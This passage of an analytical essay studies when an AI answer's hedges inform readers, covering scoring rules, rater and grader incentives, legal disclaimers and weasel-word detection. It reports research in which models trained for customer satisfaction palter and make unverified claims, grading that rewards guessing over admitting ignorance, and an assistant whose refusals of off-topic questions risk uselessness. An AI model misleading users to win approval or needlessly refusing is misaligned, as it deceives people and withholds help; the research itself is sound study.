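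A greater danger is that developers may use high stakes as an excuse to hedge everything. Almost any answer could reach someone for whom a mistake would be disastrous, so a cautious developer might attach a warning to all of them. This would not help even the readers it was meant for, who still need to know which answers are safe to act on without checking. Suppose half of a system's answers are 97% certain and the other half 99.9% certain, and the tenant with 1,000 euros at stake sees the same warning on all of them. The average risk is 1.55%, an expected loss of 15.50 euros, so the tenant should pay 10 euros to check every answer. If the warning appeared only on the 97% answers, the tenant could check those and act on the rest, and the average cost per answer, including losses from errors, would fall to 5.50 euros.

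A model that doesn't know the stakes can leave the comparison to the reader. It might say, "I'm about 97% sure it's one month. If a mistake would cost you a month's rent, email your landlord first." This answer lets both tenants do the right thing.

### Readers with different thresholds

A hedge that is valuable to one reader can be worthless to another. In the table, a mistake costs 10, the error rate is 20%, and the cost of a check varies.

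| Cost of a check | Threshold | Best action with no hedges | Value of hedge A | Value of hedge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | Check everything | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | Check everything | 0.18 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | Either | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 2.5 | 25% | Act on everything | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 30% | Act on everything | 0.74 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | Act on everything | 0.30 | 0 |
| 7 | 70% | Act on everything | 0 | 0 |

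Both hedges are worth most to a reader whose threshold equals the overall error rate of 20%. Before seeing the hedge, that reader has no reason to prefer either acting or checking, so even weak evidence can settle the choice. Hedge C has value only for thresholds between 18% and 27%, while Hedge A has value for thresholds between 8% and 64%.

Even hedge A is worth nothing to readers at the top and bottom of the table, because it doesn't change what they do. At the top, a reader with a threshold of 1% has to check the plain answers as well, because 8% of them are wrong. At the bottom, a reader for whom checking is almost as bad as making a mistake will act even on hedged answers that are wrong 64% of the time. Whether a hedge passes the third test therefore depends on the reader.

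A single hedge can't serve all these readers, because it sorts answers into only two groups. Suppose the system can sort its 100 answers into three groups: 50 answers of which 1 is wrong, 28 of which 5 are wrong, and the 22 that carry hedge A, of which 14 are wrong. With only one hedge, the system must either hedge the middle group or leave it unhedged. The table shows the loss per answer under each choice for a reader who loses 1 by checking an answer and for a reader who loses 3.

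| Where the system hedges | Check costs 1 | Check costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| On the riskiest 22 answers | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| On the riskiest 50 answers, in the same words | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| A mild hedge on 28 and a strong one on 22 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

Hedging the middle group helps the reader who can check answers easily, but it makes the other reader check 28 answers, of which only 5 are wrong. If the AI uses both a mild hedge and a strong one, both readers get the best result available, because the first checks after either hedge and the second checks only after the strong one.

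More grades of hedging would suit more readers, up to the number of risk levels the system can tell apart. Readers also have to be able to tell the grades apart, which may not be possible with words, because people understand a word like "possible" so differently. A percentage would be clearer if the system's percentages are accurate.

### Questions asked out of curiosity

Many questions have no decision attached. Someone who asks an AI system when the last mammoths died has no L or c, so a hedge may seem worthless to them.

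But people often later use what they learn in ways they can't foresee. The curious reader might repeat the date in a school lesson, or bet a friend on it. Levinstein suggests valuing a degree of belief by averaging over the decisions someone might base on it, and shows that this leads to a familiar way of scoring forecasts.

Take a reader who believes that an answer has a probability x of being wrong, and who may face a decision with any checking threshold q. If the answer is in fact wrong, the reader makes a mistake in every decision with a threshold above x, by acting when a check would have been better. Measured against the best choice, that mistake costs L − c. If the answer is right, the reader makes a mistake in every decision with a threshold below x, by paying c for a needless check. Dividing by L turns these costs into 1 − q and q. Adding them up over all thresholds gives:

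Loss if the answer is wrong = ∫ from x to 1 of (1 − q) m(q) dq

Loss if the answer is right = ∫ from 0 to x of q m(q) dq

Here m(q) is the weight that the reader gives to decisions with threshold q. It combines how likely such decisions are with how much is at stake in them. If every threshold gets the same weight, m(q) = 2, the losses are (1 − x)² and x². This is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good probability forecasts are.

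The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually hold. Suppose a system assigns an answer an 80% chance of being right. Its expected Brier loss is 0.16 if it reports 80% and 0.20 if it reports 100%. Under a rule that measured the absolute distance from the truth, the expected loss would be 0.32 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%, so the system would score better by dropping its hedge.

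Schervish (1989) linked scoring rules to decisions in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proving that every proper scoring rule is a weighted average over thresholds of this kind. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a more accessible proof for smooth rules and notes that a rule is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds has some weight. Under a strictly proper rule, any difference in risk affects the score, because some possible decision depends on it.

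Hedge C therefore has some value for the curious reader. If readers use the error rates behind each hedge as their probabilities, the average Brier loss is 0.160 without hedges, 0.106 with hedge A and just under 0.159 with hedge C. Hedge A removes about a third of the loss and hedge C about 1%. Hedge B leaves it at 0.160, however well calibrated it is.

Equal weights aren't always appropriate. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Levinstein says this is roughly right for predicting whether his house will burn down, because a risk of 1% and a risk of 0.01% justify very different insurance policies. For rain, he cares mostly about thresholds near the middle, since he doubts any of his decisions will depend on whether the chance is above or below 5%. Developers who score a model's hedges face the same choice, because a rule that suits trivia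 may give too little weight to the small risks that matter in questions about medicines.

These scoring rules evaluate only probabilities. Hedge C gets the same score whether or not it names its source, even though naming it was worth 0.38 hours per answer to the reader in the main example. Training a system on such a score alone would not reward it for explaining its uncertainty.

### Do people weigh risk against cost?

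The calculations so far describe what an ideal reader should do. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Act or Clarify?* whether people behave roughly this way when they can ask a question before acting. They predicted that people would ask more when they were unsure, and that uncertainty would matter most when the alternatives to asking had serious downsides.

In the first experiment, 125 people read short scenes, such as one in which a customer walks into a bar and asks, "What drinks do you have?" They chose whether the bartender would ask what the customer wanted, list every drink, or list only one of two kinds. In some versions, customers were equally likely to want either kind, and in others they almost certainly wanted one of them. The menu had either four drinks or eight, and the longer menu made a full list more tedious.

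With the long menu, uncertainty about what the customer wanted multiplied the odds of asking by about five. With the short menu, it made no clear difference. Participants who were unsure tended to list all four drinks instead, which was an easy way to be safe.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with a model based on expected regret, which is how much someone stands to lose by acting now rather than with full information. For someone reading an AI answer, it is pL, and the checking threshold is where pL equals what the reader gives up by checking. In the model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret instead of jumping at a threshold.

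The model's values are estimated from the data, on a scale where the ideal reply is worth 1 and listing the wrong drinks is worth 0. Listing everything is worth 0.32 less than the ideal reply with the long menu of eight drinks, and 0.11 less with the short menu of four. Listing only one kind of drink has about a 49% chance of being wrong in the uncertain scenes and 17% in the others. With the long menu, a bartender who doesn't ask therefore does best to list everything when unsure, with an expected regret of 0.32, and to guess when fairly sure, with an expected regret of 0.17. With the short menu, listing everything is best in both cases, and the expected regret is 0.11. So only the long menu gives an unsure bartender more reason to ask than a fairly sure one.

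The model fitted the data significantly better than versions that left out either uncertainty or cost. It reproduced how often people asked, but not all of their other behavior. For example, when participants had no information about the customer's preference, they tended to choose whichever kind of drink the scene had mentioned last.

The second experiment used requests for action and varied how much harm a mistake would do. In one scene, a friend says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet does little harm. In a higher-stakes scene, the participant might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The analysis covered 118 people, who rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask, act or do something else.

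Some uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points compared with none, but more uncertainty, such as a third cabinet, raised it no further. This is consistent with a threshold, since a random guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three, and both risks are high enough to justify a simple question. Ratings for acting straight away fell by about 26 points with some uncertainty and by another 8 with more. The second drop may be partly an artefact, because anyone willing to guess had to divide their ratings among three cabinets instead of two.

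Higher stakes had a smaller effect, raising the rating for asking by about 4.5 points (95% interval 0.4 to 8.5) and lowering the ratings for acting by 6.6. A small effect is not surprising, since people who already think asking is worthwhile at low stakes have little room to change. Scenes with a risk of 3% instead of 50% would have better tested whether people adjust their thresholds to the stakes.

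The experiments also never varied how hard it was to ask, as Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't establish what happens when checking becomes easier, as it does when a hedge names its source. Participants could tell how uncertain they were by counting cabinets or reading a sentence about customers. Someone reading an AI answer has to judge this from the wording, and experiments with hedged answers are needed to find out how well people do it.

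## Why speakers hedge without informing, and what it costs

The choice of whether to hedge can affect speakers and readers differently. A doctor or a company can lose money or reputation if a confident statement turns out to be wrong, while few people complain about a needless "this may vary".

### The speaker's threshold

Let B be the blame that a hedge saves the speaker if the answer is wrong, and h the cost of adding the hedge, such as sounding less knowledgeable. If the probability of error is p, the hedge saves pB on average, so hedging pays when

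p > h / B

The speaker's threshold for hedging has the same form as the reader's threshold for checking, c/L, but depends on different quantities. Suppose the speaker counts blame for an error as a loss of 100 and the effort of hedging as a loss of 2, and so hedges whenever the risk of error is above 2%. A reader who needs 3 hours to check an answer and would lose 10 hours to a mistake wants a warning only when the risk is above 30%. If a mistake would take 30 hours from the reader instead, the reader's threshold falls to 10%, but the speaker's stays at 2%. Making the speaker liable for the reader's whole loss would align the two thresholds only if hedging were as much of a burden to the speaker as checking is to the reader, and typing "please consult a professional" takes a few seconds.

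As h approaches zero, so does the speaker's threshold for hedging, and the speaker hedges everything that isn't certain. The earlier system illustrates the effect on readers. It can sort 100 answers into three groups: 50 with a 2% risk of error, 28 with an 18% risk and 22 with a 64% risk. It has only one hedge, and the reader's threshold is 30%.

| Cost of a hedge, as a share of the blame | Answers hedged | Value of the hedge to the reader, in hours per answer |
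|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 0 |
| 30% | The riskiest 22 | 0.74 |
| 10% | The riskiest 50 | 0.40 |
| 1% | All 100 | 0 |

The system can sort its answers equally well in every row. Only the penalties the speaker faces change, and they can make the hedge worthless by leading the speaker to use it too often or too rarely.

Blame also affects which hedge a speaker chooses. "This depends on when you signed the contract" excuses only mistakes about the date, while "this may vary" excuses any mistake. If the date causes half the errors, the specific hedge leaves the speaker open to blame for the other half. A speaker who cares mainly about avoiding blame will therefore probably choose the general warning, even though the specific one is usually more useful to the reader.

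All this assumes that people accept the hedge as an excuse. Regular clients might stop accepting it once they notice that it comes with every answer, which would lower B and raise the speaker's threshold. Someone who asks only one question can't notice this pattern.

### How precise people choose to be

In ordinary conversation h can be quite large, because listeners dislike vague answers. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had participants in three studies rank estimates by preference, and proposed that people trade accuracy against informativeness. Their follow-up, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), describes one question, which asked how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. The two estimates were 140–150 and 50–300. Participants knew the right answer was 159, which only the wider range contains, yet 90% preferred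 the narrower one.

Listeners do care about errors, but Yaniv and Foster suggest that they judge an error relative to the precision the speaker claimed. Their measure divides the distance between the truth and the middle of the range by the width of the range. The estimate 120–140 scores about 1.5, whereas 130–132 scores 14, although both miss by about the same number of countries. A speaker can improve this score by widening the range, but a wider range tells the listener less.

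In one of the 1997 experiments, 44 University of Chicago students answered 42 general-knowledge questions as if a friend had asked them in casual conversation. They chose how precise to be, for example by naming a century, a decade or a single year. Their ranges contained the correct answer 55% of the time. Another 43 students had to give ranges that they were 95% sure of. Their ranges were not significantly wider than the first group's and contained the correct answer only 43% of the time. A typical student in this group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time.

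These ranges were badly calibrated but still informative. Within each student's answers to the "friend" version, wider ranges tended to have larger errors, with an average correlation of 0.82. When a student named a decade, the truth was usually within a decade or two, and the error exceeded ten times the stated width in only 1.8% of cases. A listener who learned to read "the 1920s" as "probably between 1900 and 1950" would do fairly well.

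So these speakers erred towards too much precision. One reason Yaniv and Foster give is that a listener notices a vague answer at once but may discover an error much later. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) also found that people who knew little about a question often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even though they were free to give coarser ones. They could avoid this when "don't know" was an option.

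The students had nothing to lose by being wrong, so their answers are good evidence that vagueness has a social downside but don't show much about how people would behave if their reputation or licence were at risk.

### What rounding does to a forecast

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. In their report, they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as favorable. The general who wrote the report later said he had expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good".

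In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell this story and then test a common defence of such language, the claim that world politics is too complex for finer estimates to mean anything. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The forecasts came from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015.

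The forecasters had given percentages. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into as many categories as a given vocabulary offers, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three levels of confidence, for instance, a forecast of 95% becomes 83.3%. They compared Brier scores, where lower is better, before and after this rounding. The table gives the average increase in score for all participants, for untrained people working alone, and for "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year.

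| Vocabulary | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We assess" or "we judge" (2 categories) | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence (3) | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Seven unequal categories in current US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because their original scores were so good. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding to two categories turns the 2% into 25% and raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. Outliers also raise the averages, but even the median increase for superforecasters with two categories was 142%. Vague wording therefore loses the most information when the speaker is well informed.

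Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to verbal estimates, but in their results, seven well-chosen phrases reduced accuracy by less than 1% for forecasters as a whole, while "we assess" reduced it by almost a third. Having too few grades of doubt is a bigger problem than using words, and an AI system that attaches "I think" to half its answers has only two grades.

The calculation probably understates how much is lost by using words in practice, because it assumes that every reader takes a phrase to mean the middle of its official range. Kennedy, for example, didn't read "a fair chance" as 30%. The calculation is also a simulation, so nobody assigned some forecasters to use words and others to use numbers. Forecasters who had to choose a phrase from the start might have thought about the questions differently.

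Vagueness can even slightly reduce the harm done by an overconfident speaker. In one case, when Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into seven equal categories, the median score for all forecasters' most extreme estimates improved by 0.5%, presumably because rounding moved some overconfident forecasts of 0 and 100% away from the extremes.

### "Meaningful" warnings in company forecasts

US securities law draws an explicit line between warnings that inform and warnings that only protect. In 1995, Congress worried that the threat of lawsuits was discouraging companies from publishing forecasts, so it created a safe harbor. Under the U.S. Code, a company isn't liable to private plaintiffs for a forecast if it labels the forecast as one and adds "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the results materially different. (There are other routes to protection,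 for example if the investors can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false.)

This is close to the proposed test that a hedge should name the source of the doubt. According to the congressional report on the law, boilerplate, or stock wording that fits almost any company, is not enough, and courts have refused to protect it. In *Asher v. Baxter*, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains, the court held that unless the company's warnings had identified the risk that came true, it could not decide whether they were adequate without discovery, the stage at which a company has to hand over internal documents. A company can't know in advance which risk that will be, so a strict version of this rule might encourage it to list every risk it can think of.

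*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) examines whether specific warnings tell investors more than vague ones, using the risk section that listed US companies have had to include in their annual reports since 2005. To score specificity, software counts the names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and divides the total by the number of words. A sentence saying that the China business relies on Microsoft scores higher than one saying that a geographic segment relies on a supplier. Accounting students who rated a sample by hand gave similar scores.

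The more specific the risk section, the more the company's share price moved, up or down, in the three days around publication, after allowing for many other features of the company and its report. Trading volume rose too. Specific reports might simply have come from companies whose shares always moved more, so Hope and colleagues compared the 2006 scores with share prices from 2001 to 2004, before the sections were compulsory, and found no relationship.

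A price movement shows only that investors treated the report as news, which they might also do with a misleading warning. Better evidence comes from analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who had to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company alongside their main one. A wide gap between the two should mean that the share price is likely to end up far from the main valuation a year later. Hope and colleagues found that this held only for companies with more specific risk sections. Their method doesn't show whether companies named the right risks. Companies also choose how specific to be, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

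Companies can also have reasons unrelated to blame for avoiding specific warnings. Those with more to lose by revealing information to competitors wrote less specific ones.

Boilerplate warnings persist even though the law asks for specific ones, which seem to help investors. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a working paper, offers an explanation. It examines 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled explicitly on a company's warnings. Going from the more specific quarter of warnings to the less specific quarter lowered by 13.7% the probability that the judge would find them inadequate. The same step from shorter to longer warnings lowered it by 7.6%, although this result was weaker after controlling for the topics covered.

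The judges' reasons fit these numbers. One judge, in dismissing a case against Motorola, noted that the risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another approved warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had already accepted. The most common reason for finding a warning inadequate was that it left out an important risk, and a general warning leaves out fewer risks.

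The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these reports, seems to create a similar incentive. In a random sample of 200 letters in which it questioned companies' risk sections, 57 asked the company to add a risk and only 7 asked it to remove one. The letters also often asked for more specific wording. According to the American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?*, a company with more than 15 pages of risks must now add a two-page summary. The summary makes a long list easier to read but doesn't remove the incentive to write one.

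The working paper can't establish that vague wording caused the favorable rulings. Vaguer warnings may have been better in some unmeasured way, and the court sample includes only companies that were sued. Still, the results suggest the opposite of what the official guidance says.

Protecting speakers from lawsuits may also benefit the public. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) summarizes research by Huang and Zang in which compulsory risk disclosures safeguarded companies against litigation, and describes the outcome as good for everyone. Congress similarly hoped that with the safe harbor, companies less afraid of lawsuits might publish forecasts they would otherwise withhold. Even a poorly hedged forecast can be more useful to investors than none. This is an argument for giving speakers some protection, but that protection doesn't have to favor vague warnings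 over specific ones.

### Raters, graders and lawyers

The same arithmetic applies to a language model even if it doesn't fear blame. Training makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely, and the scores used in training work like B and h.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that these scores penalized hedges. They gave a publicly available reward model, which predicts raters' preferences, questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and doubtful ones scored −1.86. Since the openings named no capital, the model was penalizing the wording alone.

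The human ratings behind that reward model showed a smaller bias. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters were biased against doubt rather than drawn to certainty. These ratings are weaker evidence than the test on the reward model, because people may hedge more on hard questions, and some of the hedged texts may have been worse answers.

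In two families of models, the versions trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than doubt, while the versions without this training expressed doubt more often. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results help explain how a reluctance to hedge could have arisen but don't describe current models.

Rater bias raises h in the speaker's formula. B may also be low, because a rater can only penalize a wrong answer after noticing that it is wrong. If a rater never checks facts, B is zero, and any dislike of hedges makes a flat answer the better choice.

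Automatic grading can create a related problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model maximizing its score should never admit ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is better than "I don't know" only when p is above 75%.

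This argument concerns leaving a question unanswered. A grader who looks only at correctness gives "probably one month" the same mark as "one month", so hedging doesn't affect the score. But because this grading gives no credit for a well-placed hedge, it does nothing to counteract even a slight bias among raters.

OpenAI's ranking of responses puts a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, so it would give some credit for hedging a wrong answer. How much hedging this encourages depends on the size of the gaps between ranks, which OpenAI's ranking doesn't specify. If the penalty for a confident wrong answer is nine times the penalty for hedging a right one, a model scores best by hedging whenever its risk of error is above 10%. If the penalties are equal, it should hedge only when that risk is above 50%.

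Models may also reproduce the human habit of hedging according to the speaker's position. In a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, models hedged more when they played a citizen addressing a monarch, although the trivia questions were no harder. Politeness or fear of blame may explain this, but the extra hedges came from the speaker's role, not the risk of error.

Companies that run chatbots can be blamed for unreliable answers. The economist Gans reads their standing warning that answers need checking as "don't blame us if this isn't reliable", and points out that users get no guidance on how to check. The warning costs the company almost nothing and is the same for every answer, so it can't help users decide which answers to check. Gans also describes another form of caution, which he and his colleagues built into an AI teaching assistant for university courses. The assistant refuses questions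 that seem unrelated to the course, so it makes fewer mistakes but also answers fewer questions. He argues that too much of this caution would make it useless.

A model can therefore hedge its claims too little and still surround them with warnings. It might tell the tenant, "You must give one month's notice. This may vary, please consult a professional." Raters who dislike doubt would prefer the flat claim, and the general warning covers the company against any mistake. "Probably one month, but the period depends on when you signed the contract" would help the tenant more. But these raters would tend to mark it down for "probably", and it would protect the company only against mistakes about the date.

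## What can be judged from the wording of a single answer

Someone reading a single AI answer has only its wording to go on, and doesn't know what the system's raters rewarded or how often its hedged answers turn out to be right. Computational linguists have tried for years to sort hedges by their wording, first in scientific papers and encyclopedia articles and more recently in language models' answers. Their results give some idea of how much a careful reader, or a program, can learn from wording alone.

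### Uncertain sentences and weasel words

Every year, the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) sets researchers a shared task, which in 2010 was to build programs that find uncertain sentences. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes the two kinds of text the programs had to process and the rules human annotators followed for each.

Annotators of biomedical papers marked hedges such as "may", "suggest", "probable" and even "or". They marked some phrases only as a whole. In "mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", neither "raises" nor "question" expresses doubt on its own, but "raises the question of" means roughly "suggests". The annotators also marked how far the doubt extends. Here it covers the cystitis but not the thickening, so a program collecting facts could record the thickening and leave out the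 cystitis.

The annotators marked weasel words in Wikipedia articles. These words make a sentence seem to make an important point when it is vague, misleading, evasive or ambiguous. For example, "Some people claim that this results in a better taste" doesn't identify who makes the claim. The list of typical weasel words includes "may" and "probable", but also "clearly", "legendary" and "most", which express no doubt.

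Many words were therefore on both lists. Farkas and colleagues warn that a word on the Wikipedia list is not always a weasel word, because the context may justify it, and they deliberately included paragraphs where it did. This makes the Wikipedia half of the task fairly close to telling defensive vagueness from an informative hedge.

The University of Szeged's web page for the task, *CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, lists 22 teams for the biomedical papers and 16 for Wikipedia. Their main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that the annotators had marked) with recall (the share of marked sentences that the program flagged). *You Should Probably Read This* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) reports that the best Wikipedia program in 2010 scored 60.2 out of 100. A program that flagged every sentence would have scored about 38, since the annotators had marked 23% of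 them.

Later programs scored 67.5 and then 70.2. The second score is slightly inflated because Katerenchuk and Levitan tried many models on the test sentences and reported the best result. The best score they cite for finding hedges in biomedical papers is 86.2, so hedges seem to be much easier to find than weasel words. They also trained a program that saw only the grammatical category of each word, such as noun or verb. It scored 55.7 on Wikipedia, not far below the winner in 2010. Programs can apparently identify many weasel sentences by learning what they usually look like, without assessing whether the claim has support. Today's language models are far larger and may well do better.

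People don't fully agree either. In *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) had two annotators apply the CoNLL rules to sentences about genetically modified crops. Their agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed about a sentence saying that cassava production had increased "more than threefold", because one annotator thought "more than" made it uncertain. Choi and colleagues also trained a program on the CoNLL sentences, but it didn't work reliably on these new texts.

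### Weasel words in AI answers

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked for similar language in the answers of AI models. They start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to its truth, and divide it into four main kinds:

- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that dodge a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases."
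- Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance, as in "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone."
- Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

An AI model did most of the judging. Its instructions for weasel words were to look for vague or evasive language, "particularly" qualifiers such as "some", "many", "might" and "could". But informative hedges use those words too. For example, the tenant needs to hear that "it might be two months if you signed after the law changed".

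To check the AI judge, Liang and colleagues had ten people judge each of 30 conversations for each kind of bullshit. Participants saw only the user's question and the model's reply, as an ordinary reader would. They barely agreed about weasel words. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.03 for weasel words and 0.18 for empty rhetoric.

The AI judge matched the majority's verdict on weasel words in 83% of the conversations, but most conversations got the same verdict, so a judge could often match the majority by giving the most common answer. Kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.21. Where at least eight of the ten people agreed, however, the judge matched them every time, so some cases do seem clear. In a second study, people who read the judge's reasoning agreed with it about weasel words 90% of the time, but Liang and colleagues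 acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced them.

The main experiment trained two small Llama models in a simulated online shop to give answers that satisfied customers. Top ratings became 48% more common, but weasel words also increased by 27%, empty rhetoric by 40%, and paltering and unverified claims by more than 55% each. In a separate test on political opinions, the share of answers with weasel words ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o-mini. These models are old. Declining to take a side on a political question can also be the right thing to do, so the shares don't measure how often answers were bad.

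In the shop, Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of language lowered a score for the buyer's choice. Weasel words lowered it by 0.15 before the training and had no clear effect afterwards. Paltering lowered it by 0.49 before and 0.89 after. Paltering therefore did the most damage, and it is also the hardest for a reader to spot, because the reader must already know the facts to see what an answer leaves out.

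In one of their examples, a useful hedge becomes a vague one after training. A buyer wants a television with HDR, a display feature, but the shop's data don't show whether any of the three models has it. Before the training, the assistant says that it lacks this information, recommends one set while admitting that it isn't certain, and suggests checking the specifications page. Afterwards, it says that two of the sets are "likely" to have HDR and "might" meet the buyer's needs. A buyer can see that the first reply is more useful, since it explains why the assistant is unsure and suggests a quick check, but can't tell that the "likely" in the second reply isn't based on any evidence.

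### Doubt, politeness and habit

A more recent coding scheme is designed to exclude hedges that mean nothing. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studies receptiveness, which is language that shows a willingness to engage with someone else's view. An AI judge scores ten features, including hedging, from 0 to 4 and quotes evidence from the text for any score above 0. Under the instructions, a response should score towards 0 for hedging if it contains "Only empty filler with no real limit on certainty".

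This is close to the distinction readers of AI answers need, but the instructions don't explain how to recognise a real limit. They list "I think" and "it depends" as examples of hedging, and either phrase can be filler. One benefit they give for hedging is that it makes the other person less inclined to argue, but a merely polite hedge can do that too. Isley and colleagues found that their overall score correlated at 0.48 with people's ratings of receptiveness, compared with 0.34 for existing software that counts features of the wording. Judging words in context therefore seems to help, but the comparison covers all ten features together, so it provides little evidence about the rule on filler.

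Their other results show how easily an AI model can soften the language of an opinion without changing the opinion itself. They took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them using techniques such as hedging, acknowledging the other person's perspective and stressing points of agreement. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases. In an experiment, 200 people rated the rewritten versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The rewrites changed several things at once, so hedging alone can't explain the higher ratings. Still, a hedge that carries no information about error may be worth including as a courtesy, provided the reader doesn't mistake it for doubt.

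Human writing has the same ambiguity. In 1953, Watson and Crick introduced their structure for DNA with the words "We wish to suggest a structure". Choi and colleagues mention that scholars have argued about whether this modesty was real. They also quote the linguist Myers, who claims that hedging is so common in research articles that an unhedged statement is probably not new knowledge. If he is right, scientists hedge partly by convention, and a hedge in a paper may be more a sign that the claim is new than that its authors doubt it.

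### Four questions to ask about a hedge

"Is this a weasel word?" is evidently a hard question to agree on. Narrower questions might be easier. Here are four proposals, which nobody seems to have tested on readers:

1. Would the sentence fit any other question unchanged?
2. Does it say what could be wrong?
3. If it were deleted, would a sensible reader act differently?
4. Does it survive when the question is replaced by an easy one?

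The fourth question identifies some hedges that the first misses. "Notice periods vary from place to place" would make no sense in an answer about a sore knee, but a system could attach it to every question about moving out, however easy. The tenant could ask, "Do I have to tell my landlord that I'm leaving?" If the answer includes the same warning, the warning probably has little to do with how hard the question is. This check goes beyond reading a single answer, but it takes only a few seconds.

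The table applies the questions to the three answers about the notice period. The plain answer, "You must give one month's notice", has no hedge. The last answer has two, which are best considered separately.

| Hedge | Fits any question? | Says what could be wrong? | Would deleting it change what the tenant does? | Survives an easy question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This may vary, please consult a professional" | Yes | No | Seldom | It easily could |
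| "Probably" | Yes | No | Depends on the stakes | Only a trial would tell |
| "The period depends on when you signed the contract, so look at the date on it" | No | Yes, the date | Yes, unless the tenant already knew | No, it would make no sense |

The questions separate the disclaimer from the advice about the date, but they can make "probably" look less informative than it is. Hedge A in the earlier calculations tracked error well, and it could have been a bare "probably". So a hedge can fail the first two questions and still be very informative to someone who knows the system's record.

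Some general warnings also deserve attention. "Ask a pharmacist before you stop taking this" would fit questions about hundreds of medicines, but deleting it could lead a sensible patient to do something dangerous. When the first and third questions give different results, the third should normally count for more, because it tests more directly how useful the hedge is.

Of the four tests of a useful hedge, wording can settle only whether the answer names a source of doubt, and that only in part. The reader can also partly judge whether the hedge should change what they do. The tenant knows the consequences of a mistake and can see that checking a date is easy. But the decision also depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, and "probably" doesn't convey that precisely.

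The other two tests, tracking error and absence when confident, need more than the wording of one answer. An automated judge, for example, can estimate how decisive an answer sounds, but not whether the model would give the same answer if asked again. Liang and colleagues therefore went beyond the wording for their "Bullshit Index":

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between whether a model asserts a statement in its answer to the user and the probability it assigns to that statement when asked separately. The index is near 0 if the model's assertions follow those probabilities or consistently reverse them, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. Training for customer satisfaction raised the index by about 0.29. A customer could not have calculated it from the answers alone.

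### Reasons for doubt that aren't real

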